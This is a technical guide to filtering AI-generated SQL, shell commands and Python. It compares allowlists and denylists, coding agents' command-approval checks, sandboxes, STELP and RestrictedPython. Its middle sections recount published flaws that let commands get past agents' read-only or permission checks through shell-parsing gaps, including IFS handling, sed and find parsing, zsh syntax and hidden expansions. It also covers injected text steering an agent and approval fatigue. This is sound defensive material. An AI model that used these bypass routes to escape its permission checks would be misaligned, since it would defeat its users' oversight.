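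A read-only transaction would stop the `INSERT` in `region_total`, whoever owns the function. But it blocks only a fixed set of commands, and according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* it "does not prevent all writes to disk". It also doesn't stop functions that read server files or end other users' sessions, so the filter still needs an allowlist or a denylist of functions.

### A denylist at AWS

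Amazon's AWS Labs publishes an MCP server for PostgreSQL that is read-only by default. The server enforces this with a denylist of keywords and functions. In September 2026, Amazon disclosed two flaws in the check.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes the first to "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs". A separate article, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, compared the code before and after the fix. Before the fix, the denylist included the `SET` command but not the function that also changes settings, so a `SELECT` could call that function and switch off protections that the database's owner relied on. The fix added the function and several other missing entries, and made the check recognize names in double quotes.

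In CVE-2026-87911, the check missed a form of PostgreSQL's `COPY` command that passes data to a program on the database server, which could let an attacker run operating system commands there. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), the flaw affected only self-managed servers where the MCP server's account was a superuser or had permission to run such programs. AWS's main advice for both flaws is to use an account with minimal rights. Version 1.1.7, released on June 25, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, fixed both.

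An allowlist containing only `SELECT` would have blocked the `COPY` command but not the function call. Blocking the call requires an allowlist of functions, applied throughout the syntax tree. Postgres MCP Pro had one, but its tree walk never reached some parts of the tree, so the allowlist didn't block function calls there.

In its documentation, *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server*, AWS Labs tells users to treat the check as "not a security boundary" and adds that "a blocklist cannot enumerate every dangerous construct". PT Security still recommends a strict blocklist of dangerous functions for WeKnora, but the blocklist would be useful only alongside the recursive walk.

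### Choosing between the lists

PostgreSQL's release notes for version 19 make it possible to compare how the two kinds of list cope with an upgrade. In this table, the developer has upgraded the database and the filter's parser but left the lists as they were for version 18:

| New in PostgreSQL 19 | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| `WAIT`, a command that waits for a copy of the database to catch up | Permits it | Refuses it |
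| A function that removes statistics used for planning queries | Permits it | Refuses it |
| A function that raises an error if a value is missing | Permits it | Refuses it, a false rejection |
| Versions of `random` for dates | Permits them | Permits them if `random` is on the list |
| Skipping missing values in window functions | Permits it | Permits it unless the filter also compares fields |

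Keeping the old parser would help only with new syntax. The version 18 parser would stop at `WAIT` with an error, but it would accept a call to a new function because the call has the same form as any other.

An allowlist is the better choice for a filter that has to be sound, but it can reject many safe queries. HeimdaLLM refuses `SELECT *` and all outer joins, which keep rows from one table that have no match in another. It refuses outer joins because they can return rows that a required condition was meant to exclude. But a model asked which regions had no orders last month is likely to write a query with an outer join. *pgwarden-mcp* refuses table names with capital letters. It also refuses `SELECT *` on any table with hidden columns, because it has no catalog for working out which columns the star includes.

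Some of these rejections are easy to avoid. `COALESCE`, which replaces a missing value with another, looks like a function but has its own node type in PostgreSQL, so adding it to the list of permitted functions has no effect. If the filter logs the node type or function name that caused each rejection, the developer can see which rule is missing and review the feature before permitting it.

An entry on an allowlist can also permit too much. *pgwarden-mcp* allows `VACUUM` and `ANALYZE`, which help maintain a database but are not reads. The sales assistant's policy forbids any change to stored data, so its developers would have to leave both out. Because *pgwarden-mcp* inherits the read-only SQL driver from Postgres MCP Pro, anyone who uses it should find out whether their copy also leaves function names in `FROM` unchecked.

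The new versions of `random` show another weakness of lists of names. PostgreSQL allows several functions to share a name if their argument types differ, and it picks one when the query runs. Anyone who can create functions in a schema on the search path can therefore add code under a name that the filter already permits. The developer should let only trusted people create functions in those schemas, and review the allowlist again whenever someone adds one.

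## Filtering shell commands

A developer can list the functions that a SQL query can call, because they all belong to one database, but a shell command can start any program on the computer. The *shell* is the program that reads lines such as `wc -l orders.csv` and runs them. A *coding agent*, a model-driven assistant that writes and tests software, sends it many such lines a day. Agents usually filter these lines and ask the user about any that the filter doesn't approve.

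### From a line to a list of arguments

Unix-like systems have several shells, including Bash, dash and zsh. POSIX, a standard that The Open Group (2024) publishes with the engineering body IEEE, defines the language they largely share. It describes how a shell turns a line into the name of a program and a list of *arguments*, the separate strings that the program receives. This command counts the lines that contain "north" in each sales file:

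```sh
grep -c "north" $folder/*.csv
```

Suppose the variable `folder` holds the word `sales`, and the folder of that name contains two CSV files. The line then changes as follows:

```
tokens             grep  -c  "north"  $folder/*.csv
expansion          grep  -c  "north"  sales/*.csv
field splitting    grep  -c  "north"  sales/*.csv
filename matching  grep  -c  "north"  sales/june.csv  sales/may.csv
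quote removal      grep  -c  north    sales/june.csv  sales/may.csv
```

1. The shell splits the line into words and operators, such as `|` and `;`. Quotation marks and dollar signs stay in the words for now.
2. It replaces each variable with its value, and each command written inside `$(...)` with that command's output.
3. If a replacement outside double quotes contains spaces, tabs or line breaks, the shell splits the word there. A variable called `IFS` can change which characters count.
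4. It replaces words that contain wildcards, such as `*`, with the names of matching files.
5. It removes the quotation marks that were in the original line.

Field splitting did nothing here because `sales` has no spaces. It matters in the next example, where quotation marks change the number of arguments:

```sh
region="north east"
printf '[%s]\n' $region
printf '[%s]\n' "$region"
```

`printf` repeats its format for each extra argument. In Bash and dash, the unquoted variable becomes two arguments, so the second line prints `[north]` and `[east]`. The quoted variable stays one argument, so the third line prints `[north east]`. By default, zsh doesn't split unquoted variables, so both lines print `[north east]`. All three shells parse the script into the same structure, so a filter can have the right syntax tree and still predict the wrong arguments.

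The shell also determines a command's name only after expansion, so if the first word expands to nothing, the next word becomes the name. It runs each complete command, usually one line, before it splits the next one into tokens. An early line can define an alias that changes how the shell reads a later one.

POSIX also lets shells differ, for example by adding their own ways of turning one word into several. When given `echo north-{may,june}`, Bash prints `north-may north-june`, while dash prints `north-{may,june}`. As with SQL dialects, the developer has to find out which shell will run the command and match the filter to it.

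### The program parses its arguments again

The shell doesn't know what the arguments mean. Each program interprets its own:

| Command | What `-n` does |
|---|---|
| `head -n 5 orders.csv` | Takes the next argument as a number of lines |
| `sort -n orders.csv` | Sorts by numeric value |
| `grep -n north orders.csv` | Adds line numbers to the output |

The argument after `-n` is a number for `head` and a file for `sort`. A filter that limits which files a command can read therefore needs a list of every permitted program's options, including which ones take a value. It also has to handle combined options, since `sort -rn` means the same as `sort -r -n`.

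Filename matching can even turn a file name into an option. If a folder contains `orders.csv` and a file named `-l`, the shell turns `wc *` into `wc -l orders.csv`, and `wc` counts only lines instead of lines, words and bytes. This is harmless with `wc`, but some programs have options that delete files or start other programs. Whether a command with a wildcard is safe can therefore depend on the file names in the folder, and an agent may have chosen those names itself.

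### What the start of a command can't show

The simplest filtering rule checks whether a command starts with a listed prefix, such as `git status`. The command `git -C . status` does the same thing but doesn't match, so an allowlist would refuse it needlessly and a denylist would miss it.

A rule that matches only the start of a command doesn't check the rest of the line. A shell operator such as `&&` can introduce a second command, and a redirection can write the output to a file. Some programs also start other programs. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs `npm test` and stops it if it is still running after 30 seconds. A rule that permits anything after `timeout` therefore lets any program on the computer run.

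A filter with a full shell grammar can find the operators, redirections and nested commands. It still doesn't know the values that expansion will supply:

```sh
$PAGER orders.csv
```

By convention, the `PAGER` variable holds the name of the user's preferred program for reading long text, such as `less`. If a command starts with `$PAGER`, the syntax tree contains the variable in place of the program's name, so what runs depends on the session. The filter could look up the value if it had access to that session. It can't look up the output of a command inside `$(...)`, because it would have to run the command before deciding whether to allow it.

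### How four coding agents check commands

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the built-in agents in the code editors Zed and Microsoft's VS Code all let users write rules for shell commands. All four split a compound command such as `git status && npm test` and compare each part with the rules. They differ more in how much of the shell language they parse.

Codex attempts to parse the least shell syntax. Its rules determine which commands may run outside its sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, wildcard, redirection, substitution or loop, Codex treats the whole script as a single argument to the shell, so a rule that allows `git add` can't approve a script that merely contains that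 command.

Codex compares lists of arguments, not raw text. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches `gh pr view 7888`, but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. Users can attach examples of commands that a rule should or shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. An auditor should look for two problems with this design. A rule that forbids `git push` won't match that command inside a script that Codex doesn't split into separate commands, and a rule that allows everything starting with `bash -lc` approves every such script.

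Claude Code parses a shell command before comparing it with its permission rules. It splits the command at any of seven separators that Anthropic lists, and runs the whole command without a prompt only if every part is approved. It also removes some wrappers, such as `timeout`, but not others, such as `npx` or `docker exec`. If a command redirects its output to a file, Claude Code checks the file separately, so permission to run the command doesn't include permission to write to that file.

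Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `grep` and some forms of `git`, without asking for permission. In its manual mode, it still asks when `find` or `sort` comes with an unquoted wildcard, because a file name could be read as an option. It also asks when a command sets `PATH` or `IFS`, can't be fully parsed, or is longer than 10,000 characters.

Its allow rules match fewer doubtful cases than its deny rules do. If a command starts by setting a variable, an allow rule matches only when the variable is on a list of safe ones, while a deny rule matches regardless of the variable. A deny rule also applies if any part of a command matches it, even inside a loop or a substitution. Other filters could copy this approach by making allow rules match less and deny rules match more when a command's meaning is uncertain.

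VS Code splits commands with tree-sitter, a multi-language parsing library that Codex also uses. It parses PowerShell with a PowerShell grammar, and Bash, zsh and fish with a Bash grammar. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* acknowledges that this can miss differences in syntax. The differences could be large for fish, which doesn't follow POSIX. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot, the software can also approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules, so someone who adds a rule to be asked about a command may never see the prompt.

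Zed matches regular expressions against the whole command and each of its parts. Zed's *Tool Permissions* lists more than a dozen shells as compatible, from dash to PowerShell and Nushell, but doesn't specify how Zed splits commands for each. Matching ignores case by default, but program options are case-sensitive. For instance, `ls -s` prints file sizes and `ls -S` sorts by size, but an allow pattern for one also permits the other. Case-sensitive matching is therefore safer for allow patterns.

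The vendors are fairly open about the limits of these checks. In this table, the claims for Claude Code come from Anthropic's overview of its security measures:

| Agent | What the vendor claims | What the vendor disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands that match no rule need approval, as do suspicious ones that a rule allows | A deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" |
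| VS Code | A compound command runs automatically only if rules approve every part | Automatic approval is "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" |
| Zed | No setting can override its built-in rules | Those rules block only the recursive deletion of a few important folders |
| Codex | Splitting stops a dangerous command from hiding beside a permitted one | The rules are experimental and may change |

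Anthropic's overview also says Claude Code confines writing to the project folder, "creating a clear security boundary". Several published flaws let commands write elsewhere, so this description is too strong for a limit that depends on parsing commands.

### Errors in the checks

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes a vulnerability in Claude Code's read-only check, caused by errors in parsing shell commands related to `$IFS` and short command-line options. An attacker who could add untrusted text to the model's context could bypass the check and run arbitrary code. Version 1.0.93 fixed the errors. They correspond to the two kinds of parsing described above, since the shell uses `IFS` to split fields and each program interprets its own short options.

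Later versions of Claude Code had similar flaws, including two that involved programs with complicated arguments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) attributes one to an error in parsing commands for `sed`, which edits text using a small language of instructions. The error let a supposedly read-only command write to any file until version 2.0.31 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-24887 Detail* describes a parsing error, fixed in version 2.0.72, that let untrusted commands run through `find` without a prompt.

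Two others came from how commands worked together. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) reports that Claude Code didn't properly check `echo` commands that piped their output to `sed`, which version 2.0.55 fixed. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) reports that Claude Code also didn't properly account for a change of folder before a write, which version 2.0.57 fixed. After a `cd`, the same relative file name refers to a different file, so a filter has to track the current folder across the parts of a command.

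The zsh risk that Microsoft acknowledges has already led to a flaw in Claude Code. Its check for Bash commands misparsed zsh's syntax for overwriting files, which allowed writes outside the working folder on computers that used zsh. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* gives 2.0.74 as the fixed version.

Filters in other products have also missed commands hidden in shell expansions. GitHub's Copilot CLI classified some commands as read-only even though certain Bash parameter expansions in them could run hidden commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) lists version 0.0.423 as the fix. In Roo Code, another coding agent, the parser replaced some expansions with placeholders before the filter searched for dangerous content, so the filter never checked what they contained. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) describes the flaw in versions up to 3.54.0. Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026)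 reports that the project has ended and will not release a fix. It also reports that a hidden command could pass Mistral Vibe's approval check until version 2.25.4.

Claude Code appears most often among these cases, but that doesn't mean its check is worse than the others. It tries to interpret more of the language than Codex does, and Anthropic invites researchers to report flaws. The problem also extends beyond one company. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a survey by the security firm Adversa AI found mismatches with Bash in 10 of 11 open-source agents. The series of fixes suggests that correcting one construct at a time is a slow way to make such a filter sound.

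### Plain words and argument lists

It is easier to permit only commands that leave the shell almost nothing to interpret. This Python function accepts a program name and arguments made of fixed text:

```python
WORD = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9_./-]+")

def plain_command(text):
    words = text.split(" ")
    if not all(WORD.fullmatch(word) for word in words):
        raise Refused(text)
    return words
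```

The pattern excludes quotation marks, dollar signs, wildcards, operators and line breaks. Expansion, field splitting, filename matching and quote removal therefore have no effect, so the function splits the text into the same words as the shell would. The filter must still check the program's name against an allowlist and its arguments against a rule for that program. A rule for `wc` might permit `-l`, `-w` and the names of files in the project.

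The function would refuse a search for "north east", because the shell needs quotation marks to keep the two words together. But once the filter has a list of words, the application can do without the shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "-c", "north east", "orders.csv"])
```

On Unix-like systems, Python passes these strings to the operating system separately, and `grep` receives "north east" as one argument. Dollar signs, asterisks and semicolons are ordinary characters. If the tool has separate fields for the program name and the list of arguments, and the model fills in both, no code has to split a command line, and the filter can check the same list that the program receives.

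An argument list removes the shell's parser but not the program's. Text that starts with a hyphen may still act as an option. Many programs treat `--` as the end of their options, so the application can insert it before any value that the model supplies:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "-c", "--", "-5", "orders.csv"])
```

This counts the lines that contain "-5", perhaps to find refunds. The allowlist should leave out shells, because `bash -c` with a string brings back the shell parsing that the argument list avoided. It should also leave out programs that start other programs, unless the filter has a rule for the inner command. When the application gives only a short name such as `grep`, the system searches the folders listed in `PATH`, so it is safer to give the full path. On Windows, Python joins the list into one string and the new program splits it again, so the developer has another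 pair of parsers to compare.

Without a shell, the model can't use pipes, redirections or loops, but the application can provide some of these itself. For a pipe, it could accept two lists, `["sort", "orders.csv"]` and `["head", "-n", "5"]`, check each, and connect the first program's output to the second program's input. A separate tool can check the path and save output to a file. This approach is too restrictive for a coding agent that constantly needs loops and variables, but it suits an assistant that performs a few known jobs.

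### Asking a person about the rest

The application can refuse commands outside the permitted subset or ask the user to approve them. Asking avoids many false rejections, but it works only as long as the user reads the prompts. Users may develop *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve without reading after many harmless requests.

If Luo and colleagues' log-search system had asked an analyst for approval instead of refusing, it would have interrupted the analyst on nearly a quarter of the questions with one model and on none with another. All the questions were harmless, so the interruptions would mostly have gotten the analyst used to saying yes.

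Suppose a developer sees 40 approval prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. The developer would see a harmful one about once every 250 working days. After approving only safe commands for that long, few people would still be reading closely. An attacker who can steer the model can also choose when the harmful command appears, for instance in the middle of a long series of similar commands.

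Vendors have tried several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Claude Code lets the user approve a command and not be asked about it again. Approving a compound command this way can save up to five rules. Claude Code's sample prompt offers this option for `npm test`, which runs whatever test script the project's `package.json` file defines. An agent that can edit that file can therefore change what the approved command does. The user is in effect approving future code as well, so saving such a rule makes sense only if the user would let the agent run its own code without review.

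VS Code and Codex can also have a second model review approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex reviewer sees only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out. A model isn't subject to the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but Microsoft warns that its own version can be wrong. The reviewer can also approve a command that the rules wouldn't, so adding it to a sound filter would remove the filter's guarantee.

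The better way to reduce approval prompts is to limit what commands can do, so fewer of them need a decision. Codex normally runs commands in its sandbox and asks when one needs more access. Claude Code also runs most sandboxed commands without asking, once the user has turned on its sandbox. Some exceptions are still practical. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company lets common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and blocks specific dangerous ones or requires approval for them.

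A team can check whether its approval prompts still work by logging each prompt, the user's answer, and how long the user took to respond. If a few fixed commands cause most of the prompts, the team can allow each one with an exact-match rule, which removes those prompts without approving any other command. If users approve long scripts within a second or two, they aren't reading them, and the team should count those scripts as unreviewed.

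## Filtering Python code

A shell filter that allows `python report.py` allows whatever `report.py` contains, so an assistant that writes Python also needs a filter for the script. That filter can fail because it parses the script differently from the *interpreter*, the program that runs Python code. It can also fail when it builds the same syntax tree as the interpreter, because the tree doesn't always show what the script will do. A developer can remove most parsing differences with a few rules. Predicting behavior from the tree is much harder, so some systems also change how the code runs.

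### One variable, two spellings

Python accepts letters from most of the world's alphabets in names. This example comes from Viktorin (2021), in *PEP 672*, a guide to the ways Unicode can make Python code misleading:

```python
xⁿ = 8
print(xn)
```

The script prints 8 because `xⁿ` and `xn` are the same variable. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, the parser converts every name to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, which turns `ⁿ` into `n`. A filter that searches the text for `xn` finds it only on the second line, while one that checks the syntax tree finds it on both lines because the parser has already converted the names.

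*PEP 3131* (von Löwis, 2007) proposed allowing non-ASCII identifiers in Python so that people could program in their own languages. It records the objection that code would become "much harder to inspect".

The conversion applies to names but not to strings. `getattr`, which fetches an attribute whose name is given as a string, uses that string exactly as written. A filter that converts the whole text before parsing would therefore change strings that Python doesn't change. Parsing first and then comparing names is safer.

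A script can also declare its own character encoding, in a comment on the first or second line:

```python
# coding: latin-1
print(len("é"))
```

Suppose a model generates a script whose first line is the comment `# coding: latin-1` and whose second line is `print(len("é"))`. If an application saves the script as UTF-8 and runs the file, it prints 2, because UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes and the comment tells Python to read each byte as one character. If the application instead passes the script as a string to Python's `exec` function, Python ignores the encoding declaration and the script prints 1. A filter that parses the string can therefore interpret the code differently from an executor that runs the file, even if both use the same parser.

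Viktorin warns that Python is very liberal in what it accepts as an encoding declaration, and that some encodings can hide a quotation mark inside what looks like a string. Python assumes UTF-8 when there is no declaration, so generated code doesn't need one, and the filter can refuse any script that has one.

### The same version of Python

New versions of Python change the grammar. Python 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, added a `lazy import` statement, which delays loading a module until the script uses it, and a shorter way to combine lists (Python documentation, *What's new in Python 3.15*). A filter that runs on Python 3.14 would reject both as syntax errors.

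Python's standard `ast` module, which builds and examines syntax trees, can parse code using an older version's grammar. The Python documentation page *ast* calls this "best-effort" and doesn't guarantee that the result will match the older version's. The filter should therefore run on the same version of Python as the scripts.

An upgrade can also disable part of a filter without causing an error. This one is meant to check every string for forbidden file paths:

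```python
class PathCheck(ast.NodeVisitor):
    def visit_Str(self, node):
        check_path(node.s)
```

`NodeVisitor` walks a tree and calls the method named after each node's type. Python 3.8 replaced the separate node types for strings and numbers with a single type, `Constant`, but kept calling old methods such as `visit_Str`. Python 3.14 stopped calling them, so after that upgrade `PathCheck` still runs without errors but checks nothing. A filter that walked the whole tree and refused unknown node types would have rejected the scripts.

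Parsing can also crash the interpreter if the script is large or complex enough. The filter's code can't catch such a crash, so the filter should run in a separate process. The application should reject the script if the filter returns no answer.

### What the tree leaves open

With the parser, version and encoding matched, the filter has the right tree. In Python, that settles less than it does in SQL:

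```python
sum = max
print(sum([2, 3]))
```

The script prints 3. The tree shows a call to `sum`, but Python looks up the name only when the line runs, and by then `sum` refers to the function that finds the largest value. A filter can handle this by rejecting scripts that redefine a permitted name.

Attributes are harder. For `order.save()`, the tree records that something called `order` has an attribute called `save`. What the call does depends on the object, which doesn't exist until the script runs. The script also doesn't have to write the attribute in the usual way:

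```python
order.region
getattr(order, "region")
"{0.region}".format(order)
```

Each line fetches the order's region, but only the first produces an attribute node for `region` in the tree. On the other two lines, the attribute's name is inside a string, which a script could compute as it runs. Python objects also have attributes that lead to their class and from there to other parts of the interpreter, so a script can reach functions that it never names. Many filters therefore refuse attribute names that start with an underscore, but this rule is incomplete unless it also covers names inside strings.

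`eval` goes further and runs a string as code:

```python
eval("2 + 3")
```

The tree contains a function call and a five-character string, but no addition operation. The filter could parse this particular string, but not one that the script reads from a file or assembles while running. Loading an object saved in Python's pickle format can also run code.

Luo and colleagues' log-search system walks a script's syntax tree and rejects certain imports and calls. Such a check finds only functions that the script calls by their usual names, so there is good reason to run the scripts in a sandbox, as their system does.

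### Why some harmless scripts must be refused

Better analysis would settle many of these cases, but it can't settle all of them. Suppose the policy forbids writing files, and `accepts` is a filter that always stops and answers yes or no. Somebody could write this script:

```python
if accepts(my_source):
    open("note.txt", "w")
```

Here `my_source` contains the full text of the script, including a copy of the filter. A well-known technique lets a program reconstruct its own text without reading it from a file. If the filter accepts the script, the script creates a file, so the filter is unsound. If the filter refuses the script, the script does nothing, so the refusal is a false rejection. Such a script can be written for any filter, so a sound filter for the whole of Python always has some false rejections.

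The argument applies only to languages powerful enough to express the filter itself. Python is one because it is *Turing complete*, meaning it can express any computation. The small SQL grammar for totals and averages by region is not Turing complete, so a filter for it can be both sound and free of false rejections.

*Rice's theorem*, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the result from writing files to program behavior in general. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

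The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as whether the name `open` appears in the syntax tree. Those are easy to decide, and a sound filter relies on them. It can refuse every script that mentions `open` or uses a feature that could reach it indirectly. It will then refuse this one too:

```python
if 2 > 3:
    open("note.txt", "w")
```

The script never creates a file, but the filter doesn't have to work that out. It only has to be right when it accepts.

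### STELP

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, describe a system from the bank Capital One that accepts a subset of Python and controls how it runs. The name stands for Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs. A *transpiler* translates code from one programming language into another, and this one translates Python into Python with added checks:

1. STELP parses the script into a syntax tree.
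2. It compares the tree with a configuration that lists the permitted kinds of node, functions, modules and external tools.
3. It translates the tree into new code, using a separate function for each type of node. For `x = 1 + 3`, one function handles the assignment and another the addition.
4. It runs that code step by step and keeps track of the variables. It checks functions when the script calls them, and limits loops, nesting and running time.
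5. If it stops a script, a second model explains the reason to the first, which writes a new version.

The ordinary interpreter runs code that STELP built from the checked tree, so nothing parses the model's text a second time. Names that change meaning are also less of a problem, because STELP can check the function the script actually calls.

Checking during execution has a drawback, though. In one of the paper's examples, a script searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the script at the last step, after the database tool has run. If the model then rewrites the script and STELP runs it from the start, it could add the same record twice. Tools that change anything should therefore be safe to call more than once, or the system should complete as many checks as it can before the first tool call.

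### How well STELP did

Shinde and colleagues started with HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems with solutions. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to insert 12 kinds of weaknesses into the solutions, such as infinite loops and files left open. After people removed the faulty samples, 470 unsafe programs remained. The baseline was CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for known insecure patterns.

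| System | Unsafe programs blocked | Harmless programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

The gap is large, but the test favored STELP because the team configured it with the fewest permissions that the harmless programs needed and tested it on those same programs. The 98.1% therefore doesn't predict how many new programs it would allow. The configuration permitted only 25 built-in functions and eight standard modules, which would be too few for many real tasks.

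The unsafe programs were the same solutions with something added, and the addition often needed a function that the originals didn't use. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 because they called a function it didn't permit. Another 30 ended in errors such as a missing key or a division by zero, and some of those would probably have stopped in ordinary Python too. CodeShield supports only two of the 12 kinds of weakness, according to the paper. The experiment therefore compares an allowlist fitted to the test with a denylist designed mostly for other problems.

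Even without those difficulties, a perfect score on 470 programs doesn't rule out a small miss rate. If STELP missed 0.6% of such programs, it would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 470. Llama's programs were also meant to be typical examples of each weakness, not to get past STELP, so the result doesn't measure STELP's performance against an adversarial generator.

Translating code can also change what harmless programs do. In tests, STELP produced the same output as ordinary Python on all 361 programs that fitted the configuration. On 262 programs, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds and at most 520 milliseconds.

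In the test of retries, 90.2% of the programs had an acceptable version in under two retries, but 8% needed more than ten. Stopping after two or three retries instead of ten would therefore have excluded at most about 2% more of the programs in this test.

The paper doesn't state a formal guarantee. To claim soundness, a developer would have to show that every permitted function and module is harmless whatever arguments it receives, and that STELP's own functions carry out each node as its checks assume. The hardest part would be showing that a script can't get from a permitted object to a forbidden one, because the published configuration permits attribute access without listing which attributes are allowed. In one of the paper's examples, STELP blocks a method whose name starts and ends with two underscores, so it has some rule for attributes, but an auditor would need to see the whole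 rule.

### RestrictedPython

Python once included two modules for running untrusted code, `rexec` and `Bastion`. According to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, both had known bugs, and Python's developers removed them in version 2.3 to avoid giving "a false sense of security".

RestrictedPython, a library from the Zope web framework, takes a narrower approach. It replaces Python's compile step with one that accepts only part of the language and rewrites sensitive operations as calls to *guards*, functions that decide whether each operation may go ahead:

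```python
order.region                   # the script
_getattr_(order, "region")     # what runs
```

The guard runs when the script does, so it receives the actual object and the attribute's name. It can allow `region` on an order and refuse it on anything else, which a filter can't do from the syntax tree alone. Similar guards check access to list items and writes to objects. The application supplies the guards and a limited set of built-in functions, including a restricted `getattr`.

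RestrictedPython's documentation says that the tool is "not a sandbox system" and that compiling a script with it isn't enough, because the script could still call any library. Two applications that use the same version can therefore offer very different protection, so an auditor has to read the guards each one supplies.

### Two published failures

The guards work only if a script can't replace them. RestrictedPython therefore refuses scripts that use a guard's name for a function's argument, because inside that function Python would use the argument instead of the guard. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains that RestrictedPython checked only four of the five places where Python's syntax tree stores argument names. It missed *positional-only* arguments, which a caller can't pass by name and which Python has had since version 3.8, released in 2019.

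OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) gives version 8.3 as the fix. It classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, the cause AWS also gave for one of the flaws in its PostgreSQL server.

According to their change log, RestrictedPython's maintainers checked the security implications of Python 3.9's changes, and went through the changes in 3.10, before supporting those versions. The missed argument shows that a person doing such a review can overlook an addition. A program could compare the fields in Python's published grammar with the fields that the filter checks, and fail the build if they differ.

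The other flaw was in the interpreter. Python 3.11 introduced `except*`, which handles several errors at once, and RestrictedPython allowed it from version 6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) attributes the flaw to a bug in CPython, the standard interpreter, that could make it treat an object as the wrong type when a script used `except*`. A script could use the bug to bypass RestrictedPython. The filter parsed the script correctly, but `except*` didn't behave as Python's documentation said it would.

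The maintainers thought the bug should be fixed in Python itself, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026). In the meantime, they removed support for `except*`, starting with RestrictedPython 8.0. Few generated scripts need the feature, so this probably caused few false rejections. Each feature on an allowlist makes the filter's guarantee depend on more of the interpreter's code, which is a reason to leave out features users rarely need.

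RestrictedPython's documentation lists support for CPython 3.10 to 3.14 and excludes other interpreters such as PyPy. A team that relies on it should therefore wait to upgrade to Python 3.15 until RestrictedPython supports it.

### A small interpreter

A developer can also write an interpreter for just the features that the assistant needs. This one subtracts numbers and calls functions from a fixed list:

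```python
def run(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, str):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.Sub):
        return run(node.left) - run(node.right)
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name):
        if node.func.id in TOOLS and not node.keywords:
            return TOOLS[node.func.id](*[run(arg) for arg in node.args])
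    raise Refused(node)
```

If `TOOLS` contains a function `total` that looks up a region's sales, the model can compare two regions by writing `total("north") - total("east")`. The application parses that line with `ast` and passes the expression to `run`. The language has no assignments or attributes, so a script can't redefine `total` or reach an object's class.

The filter and the executor are now one program, so they can't parse the code differently. The code may still not do what the model wrote it to do. If `run` handled subtraction incorrectly, for example, the user would get a wrong answer, but the script couldn't call anything outside `TOOLS`. The developer is still responsible for what the tools do. Like STELP, `run` can reject a script partway through execution, so if any tool changes data, the application should check the whole tree before running any of it.

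However, the model loses most of Python, including its data analysis libraries. Developers will want to add loops, variables and eventually attributes. If the values are ordinary Python objects, unrestricted attribute access again lets code reach the rest of the interpreter.

`ast.literal_eval` is a very small Python interpreter of this kind that accepts only values such as numbers, strings and lists. The documentation no longer describes it as "safe", because the word was never defined there and a fairly small input can use up the computer's memory or crash the process. `literal_eval` can't write a file or call a function, so it meets a policy that forbids only those, but not one that also limits memory.

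A small interpreter suits what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the code-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes a complete program before anything processes untrusted data. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The program reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to an address written in the code. Because the program is already written, text planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address. It can still change what the email says, which no check of the program would prevent.

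## Running only what was checked, and limiting what it can do

A small interpreter runs the tree that the filter checked, so no other parser parses the model's text. A database accepts only text, but once the filter has approved the tree, it can write a new query from the tree and run that instead of the model's text. A second remedy works on any text because it limits what the database account or the operating system lets the code do.

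### Rewriting the query

Suppose the model answers the question about sales by region like this:

```sql
select Region, sum( "amount" ) /* total */
  from ORDERS group   by region -- one row each
;
```

PostgreSQL's parser ignores the comments and spacing and converts unquoted names to lower case. The resulting tree is the same as for a tidy version of the query. The filter adds schemas to the table and function names in the tree, checks it and writes this:

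```sql
SELECT region, pg_catalog.sum(amount) FROM sales.orders GROUP BY region
```

The code can be short with pglast, a Python library that contains PostgreSQL's own parser:

```python
[parsed] = parse_sql(model_text)
tree = add_schemas(parsed.stmt)
check(tree)
query = RawStream()(tree)
[reparsed] = parse_sql(query)
if reparsed.stmt != tree:
    raise Refused(query)
connection.execute(query, prepare=True)
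```

The first line fails unless the text contains exactly one statement. The developer writes `add_schemas`, and `check` walks the whole tree with a rule for each node type. All edits come before the check, so the filter also checks its own changes. An application can add a row limit to the tree in the same way, so that a stray semicolon can't separate the limit from the query.

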